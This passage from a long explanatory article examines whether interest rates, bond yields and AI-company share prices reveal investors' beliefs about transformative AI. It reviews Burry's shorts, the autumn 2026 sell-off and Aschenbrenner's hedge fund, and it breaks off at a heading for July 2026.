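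The paper adds a better test, using ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation that Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters in 89 countries. Real rates rose by about half a point on average for each percentage point that forecasters added to their growth forecasts. This implies a *θ* of about 0.5, so 30% growth would still mean a real rate of about 16%. But changes in growth forecasts explain at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The main results also exclude cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, so applying them to a jump of 28 points means assuming without evidence that the same relationship holds for much larger changes.

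There is no comparable test for extinction, and the nearest evidence is about people's own deaths. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of extinction could have a stronger effect, since dying parents may still save for their children. But people might also keep planning for the futures in which they survive, because their plans matter only in those. Cold War surveys are also relevant, but the post and the paper give conflicting accounts of them. According to the post, people who feared nuclear war saved less, while most of the findings in the paper are that they saved more.

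### Why share prices are a poor gauge

Chow and colleagues look for beliefs about AI in government bonds rather than in the shares of companies such as Nvidia, because an AI company's share price mixes together too many questions. Extinction would make the shares worthless, so fear of a catastrophe lowers the price while hope of a boom raises it. The company that builds transformative AI also might not keep the profits. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and a government might seize such a powerful technology. If the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, it has no public share price.

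Faster growth can also lower share prices even when the profits do arrive. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate. If dividends grow at a rate *g* forever, the price is next year's dividend divided by *r* − *g*. Faster growth raises *g*, but by the Ramsey rule it also raises *r*, by *θ* times as much. The table shows what happens to the average share when growth rises from 2% to 3%, assuming that *ρ* is 3%, that dividends grow as fast as the economy, and that there is no risk:

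| *θ* | Price at 2% growth (multiple of next year's dividend) | Price at 3% growth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 | +33% |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | none |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | −17% |

Good news about growth raises share prices if *θ* is below 1 and lowers them if it is above 1. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this, but its formula and example both agree with the table.) Economists who study asset prices usually assume *θ* is below 1, while macroeconomists often assume it is above 1, and a study of mortgage borrowers cited in the paper implies a value of about 10.

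A forecaster can still make money on AI shares, because the table describes the average share and a chipmaker's profits can grow much faster than the economy. But investors can't infer a date for transformative AI from a high share price, even a record one. A government bond is easier to interpret because its payments don't depend on who profits from AI.

### Betting that rates will rise

Chow and colleagues suggest two trades to people who still believe in short timelines. One is to bet on rising real rates by shorting long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when yields rise. The percentage fall is roughly the rise in the yield multiplied by the bond's duration, a measure of how long its owner waits for the payments. LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-protected US bonds, had a duration of about 20 years, so by this estimate a rise of three percentage points would cut its value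 by about 60%. The estimate overstates the loss when yields rise a lot. A bond with a single payment in 20 years would lose about 44% if its real yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%, which would still give a short seller a very large profit.

The authors apply the same method to the $17 trillion of US government bonds in private hands, which had an average duration of about four years. A three-point rise in interest rates would cut the bonds' value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would come from bonds with over ten years to run, so they estimate that at least $1 trillion is "on the table" if the market is wrong. They mention one person who had made the trade, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote publicly that he was or had been short 30-year government bonds.

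The other trade is to save less or borrow more at today's rates and spend the money now, for instance on AI safety research. The borrower would never have to repay the loan if AI killed everyone, and could repay it easily if AI made them rich.

### The objection that the money comes too late

Readers on the Forum objected that the first trade pays out when the winner has little use for the money. Suppose a fund manager is sure that AGI will arrive in 15 years, and that other investors will catch on only three years before it does. The manager shorts bonds, ties up capital as collateral for 12 years, and then makes a fortune with three years left to spend it, after which the manager is either dead or living in a world where everyone is rich. A commenter on the post by Chow and colleagues imagined having "8-figure assets but 3 years left of (normal) life", and doubted that this would tempt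 the investors who could move the market. The same commenter pointed out that an early short seller profits only if others follow, so traders who suspect that others will hold back have no reason to go first.

The efficient market hypothesis relies on somebody being able to get rich by correcting wrong prices. If nobody can, the interest rate may reflect only the beliefs of ordinary savers, most of whom have never thought about when AGI will arrive. Another commenter claimed that anyone who read trading firms' internal messages would find no probability assigned to transformative AI. Others found this hard to believe because plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read about AI risk. The reply was that nobody at Jane Street uses the firm's money for bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off.

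The authors had anticipated part of this objection in the post. Like Cowen, they said that a trader only has to wait for other investors to change their minds, so anyone who refuses the bet must expect AI to kill everyone practically overnight, without investors seeing it coming. They added that borrowing makes sense even in that case.

But having to wait for other investors is the fund manager's problem, because they catch on so late. The point about borrowing is stronger. A saver who expects transformative AI in 15 years has a reason to save less today, whatever other investors think, and doesn't need to win a bet to benefit. If such savers owned most of the world's wealth, real rates would be high even without speculators. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that most wealth belonged to people who weren't acting on short timelines. Another forecaster would have a reason to reconsider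 if well-informed traders had studied those timelines and rejected them, but low rates are much weaker evidence of that.

Proponents of this view also give examples of share prices reflecting information the public lacked. After news of the hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, although nobody had announced that the bombs used lithium. Commenters objected that the market had been slow to react to Covid-19. One of them had been stocking up on household supplies by 6 February 2020, two weeks before American shares began to fall. A defender of the market replied that the fall began just as several countries outside China were reporting growing outbreaks. Even if the market was slow, investors had a strong reason to correct the price, because anyone who bet on the pandemic in early February could collect within weeks, whereas the fund manager has to wait 12 years.

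### Bond yields when new models come out

In a later study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at how interest rates change when there is news about AI, which avoided the question of what the level of rates means. They first studied AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Their July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields moved from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, then repeated this with 15 days on each side.

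Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the Ramsey rule, news of faster AI progress should raise yields. Inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access to new models.

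To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and counted how often these produced changes as extreme. They also divided the releases using a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. A release counted as "faster" if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around that date, and as "slower" if it moved further away. The table gives the chance of seeing such extreme changes if releases had no connection with yields, adjusted for the number of different bonds tested:

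| Releases | 15 days on each side | 30 days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 "faster" | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 "slower" | 98% | 74% |

The fall in yields was concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner. This result remains statistically significant when any single release is left out, but not when certain sets of two or three are. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about when companies release models, gives less impressive figures of 3% and 12% for the "faster" group. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern around either group of releases, which fits the view that share prices are a poor gauge.

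In the simplest model, yields fall either because investors expect less growth or because they see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with *θ* = 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the Ramsey rule multiplies growth by *θ*. Over 30 releases, the total would be a 1.5-point fall in expected growth or a 2.9-point fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. Investors who began by expecting growth of 2% a year would now expect only 0.5%, and would have lowered their forecast mostly in response to good news about AI.

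MIT Sloan described the first version of the study as a possible sign that investors didn't expect AI to raise future consumption. The 2026 version is more cautious. It concludes that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. It also says the data aren't enough to settle why yields fall.

### How a boom could lower rates

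One possible explanation for low interest rates is that the gains from AI will go to a minority. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. In this kind of model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. Everyone else may expect to become poorer and so keep buying safe bonds, which holds the rate down.

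In 2023, Chow and colleagues had thought that people made too much of inequality. They argued that interest rates depend mostly on the wishes of the wealthiest people, and that the economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everybody. Maresca's 11% growth is far below 30%, so each argument could be right about its own scenario. But growth of 11% a year would still double the economy every seven years. If that is compatible with an interest rate near zero, then low rates can't rule out transformative AI in general.

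Even the direction of the effect depends on details that nobody can observe yet. For an earlier model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumed that each household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived. In that model, interest rates rise substantially before transformative AI.

Economists have proposed other reasons for the fall in yields. In Ricardo Caballero's model, AI gains go to wealthy households, which save much of them and so push rates down. Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, suggested in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong sign that it did. They had no such direct test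 of the explanations based on inequality or saving.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which stay under the developer's control, and rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would make sense if investors care who captures the gains from AI, but splitting a small number of releases into smaller groups makes chance patterns more likely.

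These explanations also have to account for why yields didn't rise around the "slower" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases weren't bad news. The Metaculus forecast for human-level AI by 2040 still rose by an average of half a percentage point around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the "faster" ones.

The argument about extinction is stronger than the one about abundance, because inequality makes no difference if everyone dies. A 20% chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.2% a year. If investors in general believed in that risk, it should add roughly 2.2 percentage points to the ten-year real interest rate, but the entire rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Investors as a group were probably not expecting extinction within the decade, though the rate doesn't show whether they had considered it.

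### Why a rise in yields is hard to read

If low real rates are evidence against short timelines, a rise should be evidence for them, but rates also rise for other reasons. By Chow and colleagues' figures, an increase of 1.1 points in the 30-year rate could mean that investors had gone from ruling out transformative AI to seeing a 20% chance of it by 2043. The 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%. Read in the same way, that rise would mean that investors had become convinced of short timelines in a year when ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November. Chow and colleagues attribute the rise to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

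Yields on inflation-protected bonds exclude expected inflation, but they still reflect how central banks respond to it. When inflation is high, central banks raise short-term rates faster than prices are rising, and this increases long-term real rates. Investors may also demand a higher yield because they are less sure where rates will go next.

Public debt has a similar effect. A government that borrows more has to find more buyers for its bonds, usually by offering a higher yield. If lenders doubt that it will repay them in full, they demand an even higher one. Chow and colleagues suspect that this is why one long-run series shows real rates jumping during the Napoleonic Wars, when nobody was expecting explosive growth.

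Borrowing by AI companies is the hardest cause of higher real rates to separate from expectations of transformative AI, because it is also related to AI. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with governments and home buyers for the same savings, which pushes up real rates. This only requires the companies and their lenders to expect the data centres to be profitable, and the savers who supply the money needn't expect AI to make them rich or kill them. A construction boom that ends in disappointment could therefore raise yields just as much, for a while, as a justified belief in transformative AI.

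AI may also lower real rates over the medium term by increasing demand for safe assets, even if it eventually speeds up growth, according to *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* by the bond manager PIMCO. An unchanged yield might then be the result of two large effects that cancel out.

Measuring yields around AI news, as Andrews and Farboodi do, filters out some of these other causes, but it shows only how investors respond to news, not what they already believed. Other causes also affect the returns on the recommended trade. Someone who shorted long-term bonds at the start of 2022 because they expected AGI would have made a lot of money by December, almost certainly for reasons that had little to do with AI.

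## The view that AI companies are overpriced, and the record of those who shorted them

Shorting government bonds, as Chow and colleagues suggested, suits people who expect more from AI than other investors do, while those who expect less can bet against AI companies. The best known of these skeptics is Michael Burry, who made about $100 million for himself and over $700 million for his investors by betting against American mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, according to NDTV Profit's *The Man Who Called the 2008 Crash Has Turned Bullish* (2026). In November 2025 he began arguing publicly that the AI boom was a bubble.

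### How long a chip lasts

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, subtracting part of it from each year's profit as depreciation. If it spends $12 billion on chips and expects them to last three years, depreciation is $4 billion a year. If it expects them to last six, depreciation is $2 billion a year, so it reports $2 billion more profit in each of the first three years despite spending the same cash. But if the chips then turn out to be worthless after three years, it has to write off the remaining $6 billion at once.

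Burry accused the big technology companies of exploiting this choice. *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, which would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. He said many companies had stretched their depreciation schedules from about three years to as many as six. Jim Morrow, a fund manager who agrees with him, pointed out that Nvidia now releases new chips every 12 to 18 months, so old ones should lose value sooner.

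Meta's filings support the direction of Burry's claim more than its size. Meta wrote off its servers over four to five years until 2024 and over 5.5 years from January 2025. The longer schedule cuts the yearly charge on a server by 9% to 27%, whereas going from three years to six would halve it. Roytburg also cites The Economist's estimate that a three-year schedule would reduce the yearly pre-tax profits of five large cloud companies by $26 billion, or about 8%.

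Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that the company's CUDA software keeps its hardware useful for a long time. In a memo to Wall Street analysts that November, Nvidia added that its customers write chips off over four to six years because they use them for that long, and that chips launched in 2020 were still in heavy use. Richard Jarc, an analyst who shares Burry's concern, still puts a chip's economic life at one or two years. He argues that demand for old chips is high because a few companies sell computing power below cost.

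The depreciation schedules are public, so an investor who distrusts them can recalculate the profits. Burry's bet therefore depends on other investors having misjudged how long the chips will earn money. Faster AI progress could shorten that time, because better chips make the old ones obsolete. It could also lengthen it, because old chips are worth running for longer if demand for AI grows faster than the supply of new ones.

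### Customers that Nvidia finances

Burry and other critics also object to what they call circular financing. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue, but it has only exchanged chips for shares in the developer. Those shares will be a good investment if the developer earns enough from its own customers, but they will be worthless if it fails.

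In November 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest $10 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, which runs on Nvidia chips, according to *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (Rogelberg, 2025). Nvidia's investment could cover at most a third of that spending. Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave and Nebius. Both are neoclouds, companies that rent out data-centre computing power for AI and often carry heavy debts.

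Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the planned investments were a "tiny percentage" of its revenue. The criticism continued for another year, and in autumn 2026 he was still replying that Nvidia was financing genuine demand, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026).

By then Burry had found a related worry in Nvidia's quarterly results. Customers' average time to pay had risen from 60 days to 64, and they owed $81 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Nvidia And The Next AI Trade*. At quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, four extra days add about $5 billion in unpaid bills. Nvidia attributed the delay to the timing of shipments and to longer payment terms for some customers with good credit. But customers short of cash would also pay more slowly, and one quarter's results aren't enough to tell the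 two explanations apart.

### Nvidia and Cisco

In his first newsletter essay, Burry wrote that the AI boom had "a Cisco at the center of it all", meaning Nvidia, which was then worth about $5 trillion. Cisco makes networking equipment for the internet. Its shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000, making it the most valuable company in the world at about $560 billion, and then fell by more than 80%.

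Someone can accept this comparison and still expect AI to change the world. The internet later did much of what its enthusiasts had promised, but telecoms companies had bought more equipment than they needed, and Cisco's shareholders had paid in advance for growth that came much later.

Alex Karp runs Palantir, a data-analysis software company that Burry had also bet against. He told CNBC that Burry was shorting "the ones making all the money" and called the idea crazy (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry follows up cryptic AI bubble warning*). Karp's point that Palantir and Nvidia make money doesn't answer Burry's complaint, which is that investors pay too much for the profits. Burry had described the leading companies of the dot-com boom as highly profitable too. Palantir's shares had risen by 157% that year.

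Bank of America's chip analysts had a more relevant reply. They noted that Nvidia had disclosed over $500 billion of data-centre orders for 2025 and 2026, and they saw no sign of weakening demand. They were right about the following year, when Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled. But Cisco's sales also grew quickly until shortly before they collapsed, so another good year for Nvidia doesn't refute the comparison with Cisco.

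### What the "$1.1 billion bet" cost

Large American investment managers must report some of their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. The last 13F from Burry's fund, Scion Asset Management, listed puts on about 1 million Nvidia shares and 5 million Palantir shares at the end of September 2025, with values of $187 million and $912 million. Headlines called this a bet of more than $1 billion. The German article *Michael Burry Depot* (2026) explains that those figures are notional values, and that the form doesn't give the premium, strike price or expiry date.

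Burry gave the missing details of his Palantir puts in a post on X. He had bought 50,000 contracts at $1.84 a share, for a total of $9.2 million, about 1% of the notional value. The puts let him sell Palantir shares at $50 in 2027. The share price was about $182 at the end of September 2025, so it would have to fall by almost three-quarters for the puts to break even at expiry. If it fell to $30, they would pay $100 million.

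A bettor who risks $9.2 million to receive $100 million breaks even at a probability of about 9%. Burry could therefore have made the most publicised bet against an AI company while thinking the company would probably not collapse. He could also profit from a smaller fall by selling the puts early, so the 9% is only a rough guide to what he believed.

Noah Smith's warning that a bet may hedge something else also applies here. In an earlier filing, Scion said that its puts might protect other holdings it didn't have to report. It dropped this statement from the September filing, which makes a simple bet against the two companies more likely. But a 13F leaves out short sales and most foreign shares, so outsiders never saw the whole portfolio.

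On 10 November 2025, a week after filing the form, Burry ended Scion's registration as an investment adviser and stopped managing other people's money. He no longer has to file such forms. He now invests his own money and describes his trades in a paid newsletter, so his record for 2026 rests on his own account.

### Burry's trades in November 2026

Burry had said that most of his bet against Nvidia was by then indirect. He held puts on the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, and on SMH, a chipmaker fund whose largest holding is Nvidia. On 12 November, with Nvidia in crisis after Huang's resignation, he doubled the Nasdaq puts when the index bounced. Their strike price was about 20% below the market, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Doubles Down On Nasdaq 100 Puts, Adds To Semiconductor Shorts*. He also held puts on Nvidia itself, with a $140 strike price,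 expiring in February 2027.

On Friday 20 November Nvidia's share price fell 14% to $125.53. That day Burry sold three-quarters of his Nvidia puts, all his SMH puts and half his Nasdaq puts, and bought Nvidia calls as a hedge, he told subscribers in a chat quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Bought Nvidia Calls, Cut His Semiconductor Shorts Before The Rally*. On Monday Nvidia's board reinstated Huang and the share price rose 31.5%, to about $165. At Friday's close, the right to sell at $140 was worth at least $14.47 a share. At Monday's close, using that right would have lost money, but the puts still had some value because the share price could fall again before February.

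Burry soon also sold the rest of his Nasdaq puts. Kumaresan reports in *Michael Burry Sells Remaining Nasdaq-100 Puts, Eyes Fresh Nvidia Short Near $200* that this left him with puts on Palantir and the insurer MetLife, and that he planned to short Nvidia again near $200. About a quarter of his portfolio was in cash, which he said came from profitable puts and new funding.

If his account is accurate, Burry timed his exit very well, but he may not have made money on AI overall since September 2025. Nvidia rose for most of the following year, and any puts he sold at a loss or let expire would offset the November gains. Nobody else can work out his overall profit or loss without knowing the premiums.

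An ordinary short sale is easier to score. The table shows the result, before interest and dividends, for someone who shorted Nvidia at about $187, its price at the end of September 2025. Some prices are estimates based on reported percentage changes.

| Date in 2026 | Nvidia share price | Result of the short sale |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October (record high) | about $240 | 28% loss |
| 20 November | $126 | 33% gain |
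| 23 November | about $165 | 12% gain |
| 1 December | about $158 | 15% gain |

A short seller who closed the position at the peak would have lost over a quarter of its original value, and the price then almost halved in under seven weeks.

### Shorting the neoclouds

Many sceptics preferred to short smaller companies with more debt. A neocloud borrows to buy chips, rents them out and repays the loans from the rent. If the rent falls, or if lenders demand a higher interest rate when the loans come due, little may be left for shareholders. This bet can succeed even if Nvidia's sales don't fall, because Nvidia receives its money when the neocloud buys the chips.

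On 22 October 2026 about $17 billion of shares in five neocloud and data-centre companies was on loan to short sellers, according to figures from the data firm ORTEX that CNA (2026) published. The short sellers had made about $6 billion on paper since the start of the month:

| Company | Paper profit in October, to the 22nd |
|---|---|
| Nebius | $2.94 billion |
| CoreWeave | almost $1.7 billion |
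| IREN and Applied Digital | over $1.2 billion together |
| Core Scientific | $115 million |

Those betting against Nebius gained the most in October, but they were still $3.33 billion down for the year, and must have been about $6.3 billion down at the end of September. These totals combine many investors whose results differed. The proportion of Nebius's freely traded shares on loan to short sellers rose from 15.4% at the start of the year to 20%, so some of those who profited in October probably took their positions after the worst losses. Some short sellers may not have been sceptics, since holders of a company's convertible bonds often short its shares as a hedge.

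The falls continued. By 19 November CoreWeave was about 76% below its highest price and Nebius about 66% below.

### The sell-off of October and November 2026

The Nasdaq peaked on 6 October. Two days later, traders reacted to a Financial Times report that OpenAI's projected annualised revenue was $20 billion below what some investors had expected, according to Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street*.

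Borrowing then became much harder. In September, AI-related companies issued $13 billion of high-yield bonds, the kind that riskier borrowers sell, but in October that market almost closed. By 15 October, a CoreWeave bond due in 2031 yielded over ten percentage points more than comparable government debt, a level at which traders begin to treat a bond as distressed. The cost of insuring the debt of the largest data-centre operators against default also reached a record high.

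Democrats made strong gains in the midterm elections in early November, and several of the winners had promised to resist the spread of data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq had its worst day in almost two years, losing about $2.5 trillion in market value. Nvidia lost $573 billion in market value in a week. Its shares fell 14% on 20 November after reports that the SEC was investigating its accounting.

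Several explanations for the fall overlap, and market reports are often too confident about why prices moved. For example, disappointing revenue at OpenAI gives lenders a reason to charge its suppliers more. Hedge funds had also crowded into the same shares, so they tended to sell together. According to NDTV Profit, Goldman Sachs found in late October that funds were selling existing holdings of AI shares 3.5 times as fast as they were opening new short positions. Much of the early fall thus came from owners reducing their risk, and fewer sellers were betting on a collapse.

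Nvidia's short sellers made $14.7 billion in the ten trading days to 9 November, which Hillerberg (2026), in *Nvidia short sellers beat GameStop*, called the most profitable two weeks for short sellers of any US share in at least ten years. The data firm S3 Partners put their paper profit between 6 October and 16 November at $24 billion, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia short sellers reap US$24 billion as stock extends slide*. Only about 1.2% of Nvidia's freely traded shares were on loan to short sellers, but those shares were worth $46 billion.

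Huang's return cost Nvidia's short sellers about $12 billion in a day. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Shorts Lose $12B* (2026) reported S3's estimate that they were still $4 billion ahead for 2026, so they must have been about $16 billion ahead on the Friday before. They had made at least $8 billion more than that since 6 October, which means they had lost at least $8 billion earlier in the year. Short sellers of Nasdaq shares as a whole were about $64 billion down for the year, even after the sell-off.

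Prices recovered somewhat and then slipped again. The S&P 500 lost 3.1% over November and the Nasdaq 3.8%, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026). The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reported that on 1 December Nvidia was still about 34% below its record close. Three days later Nvidia fell another 7.8% on news that it would probably delay its quarterly filing, while CoreWeave and Nebius each lost more than 11%. Oracle dropped to its lowest price since May 2023 because investors worried about its dependence on OpenAI, whose revenue was reportedly behind target again.

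Even so, the main index of chipmakers' shares was up 32% for 2026 at the close on 4 December, and the S&P 500 was up almost 7%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Anyone who had shorted the whole chip industry in January would have lost heavily. Cowen's puts on the S&P 500 were also far from paying out, because their strike price was 40% below the August level and the index had fallen only about 6% since then.

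### Falling shares and advancing AI

AI models kept improving throughout 2026, including in the months when these shares fell. The main explanations for the sell-off concerned revenue, debt, politics and Nvidia's management, not a halt in AI progress. *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) describes a jump in Nvidia's value on 23 November, which suggests that about $1 trillion of that value depended on who its chief executive was. A short seller who thought AI had reached a dead end could have made a lot of money that autumn without being right about the technology.

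In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, and reported training costs far below what investors thought necessary. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Anyone who had shorted Nvidia because they believed AI was stagnating would have profited from the fall, even though R1 was strong evidence that they were wrong.

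The fear that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips proved premature. Cheaper AI can lead people to use so much more of it that they need more chips overall, and by early November 2025 Nvidia's shares were up about 46% for the year. But Burry has since made a similar argument against the shares over the longer term, and it depends on AI getting better. He thinks companies will run small, efficient models on their own machines, which he sees as a threat to both Nvidia and Anthropic.

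A short seller can also lose money after correctly predicting that AI progress will stall. Businesses still installing existing models would need chips to run them, so Nvidia's profits could keep rising.

Interest rates make the trades still harder to interpret. A rise in rates hurts both indebted neoclouds and government bonds, so a sceptic who shorts the neoclouds and a believer in short timelines who shorts the bonds can both profit from it.

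Investors often judge the importance of AI separately from the price of AI companies. At a private event in New York in October 2026, the fund manager Stan Druckenmiller called AI one of the biggest technological shifts ever and denied that it was a bubble. He also said that Nvidia was "overearning" because competitors would eventually reduce its margins, and that his firm had cut its AI investments. If Nvidia's margins shrink, he will have been right to sell, whatever AI systems can do by then.

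Neither the sell-off nor Huang's return settled whether Burry is right, but his arguments can be tested without looking at share prices. If he is right about depreciation, cloud companies should have to write off chips well before their depreciation schedules end, and the rent for old chips should fall quickly. If he is right about circular financing, Nvidia should lose money on some of the customers it has financed.

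## The view that markets underrate AI progress, and the fund built on it

Burry thinks investors pay too much for AI companies. Others think they pay too little, because most of the market underestimates how fast AI will advance. They advise investing in suppliers of what AI developers will have to buy, such as processors, memory chips, data-centre capacity and electricity, and shorting companies whose products AI could replace, especially software companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built his hedge fund, Situational Awareness, on this view. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 67% in July.

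### From better models to a higher share price

Suppose an investor is certain that AI models will improve quickly, and buys shares in a company that makes memory chips. For the bet to pay off in the way the investor expects, five other things have to be true:

- Customers pay for the better models. So far they have. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the fund's letter to investors at length. But a technical advance may not impress shareholders. When an Anthropic researcher announced that he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, using the company's model Claude, Anthropic's shares fell, as Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s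 letter is wacky—and important* pointed out.
- Developers spend the money on more memory. A way of training models with fewer chips would break this link, as investors feared after DeepSeek released R1.
- The chipmaker keeps the profit. Rivals might build more factories, and prices would then fall.
- The share price doesn't already include all of this.
- The investor can hold on until other investors agree.

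If the investor is 80% sure of each of the five conditions, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That is the chance of being right for the stated reasons. The chance of making money may be higher, because shares can rise even if a condition fails, for instance when investors expect profits that never arrive.

Very fast AI progress could itself break the link between progress and gains on shares. Aschenbrenner expects Nvidia to sell more chips than Wall Street anticipates in the near term. But he also wrote that Nvidia "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years" if AI keeps getting better at improving itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*. He thinks such AI would erode Nvidia's advantages in chip design and software. He sees a 10% chance that governments shut AI down after a catastrophe,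 and thinks shares could then fall by 80%.

### The essay and the fund's rise

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, also called *Situational Awareness*. The Free Press quotes his prediction that AI systems would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and be smarter than any of his readers by the end of the decade. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

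His forecasts about physical supplies were more useful to an investor. He argued that only America's abundant natural gas could power a trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips, although the largest cloud companies had made climate pledges that conflicted with burning gas. Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a planned data centre in Louisiana, and the wait for large gas turbines reached six years, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

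He had never managed money professionally when he started the fund later in 2024. The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* reports that he began with about $225 million from backers including the founders of the payments company Stripe and the trading firm Jane Street. Extracts from his own letter put the amount at just over $100 million. The fund gained 193% after fees in 2025, according to the German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026).

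Outsiders could easily misread the bet from the fund's 13F filings. The filing for the end of March 2026 could give the false impression that Aschenbrenner had turned against AI. It listed $13.68 billion of positions, but $8.46 billion of this was the notional value of puts on big AI chip companies, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). He also owned companies that were converting bitcoin mines into AI data centres, and shares listed in Asia, which the form leaves out. The most important Asian holding was SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes the fast memory AI processors need.

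The fund was up about 270% for the year by the end of May and 439% by the end of June, so it gained about 46% in June.

Reports of the fund's size differ. CNBC put its assets at as much as $45 billion at the start of July, the Wall Street Journal at more than $20 billion, and Hindustan Times at $40 billion. The German article states that the $45 billion included borrowed money, which may explain part of the difference. CNBC also reported that about $10 billion remained after the crash. If nobody had added or withdrawn money, a 67% loss would mean that investors' own capital was about $30 billion before the crash.

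### Software shorts as a bet on AI progress

Aschenbrenner also shorted software and IT-outsourcing companies. Many software companies charge per user, so they lose revenue if AI lets customers employ fewer people or write their own programs. In one respect, this is a more direct bet on AI progress than owning chipmakers, because AI threatens software companies only if the models work well, while a rush to build data centres can enrich chipmakers even if the models disappoint.

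This bet did well when software shares fell in February 2026. Some reports blamed part of one day's losses on the fictional Citrini memo, which contained no new measurement of what AI could do. Short sellers profited simply because other investors had become more worried.

Investors can also become less worried. If a software share falls from $100 to $67 and then rises by 50%, it is back at about $100, and anyone who shorted it at the start and held on has gained nothing. Customers may be slow to leave, or the company may add AI to its product and charge more. Cheaper programming would also cut its costs. Someone betting against software shares therefore has to forecast who will benefit from AI as well as how good AI will be.

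A short position usually protects a fund against a general fall in the market. Owning chipmakers and shorting software gives that protection, but it also doubles the fund's exposure to changes in investors' opinions about AI. Suppose a fund owns $100 of chip shares and is short $100 of software shares. If investors lose confidence in AI, so that chip shares fall 40% and software shares rise 30%, the fund loses $70, while a fund that owned $100 of each would lose only $10. The Next Web described buying chipmakers and shorting software as the trade that had defined the year, so many other funds were exposed to the same reversal.

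### July 2026

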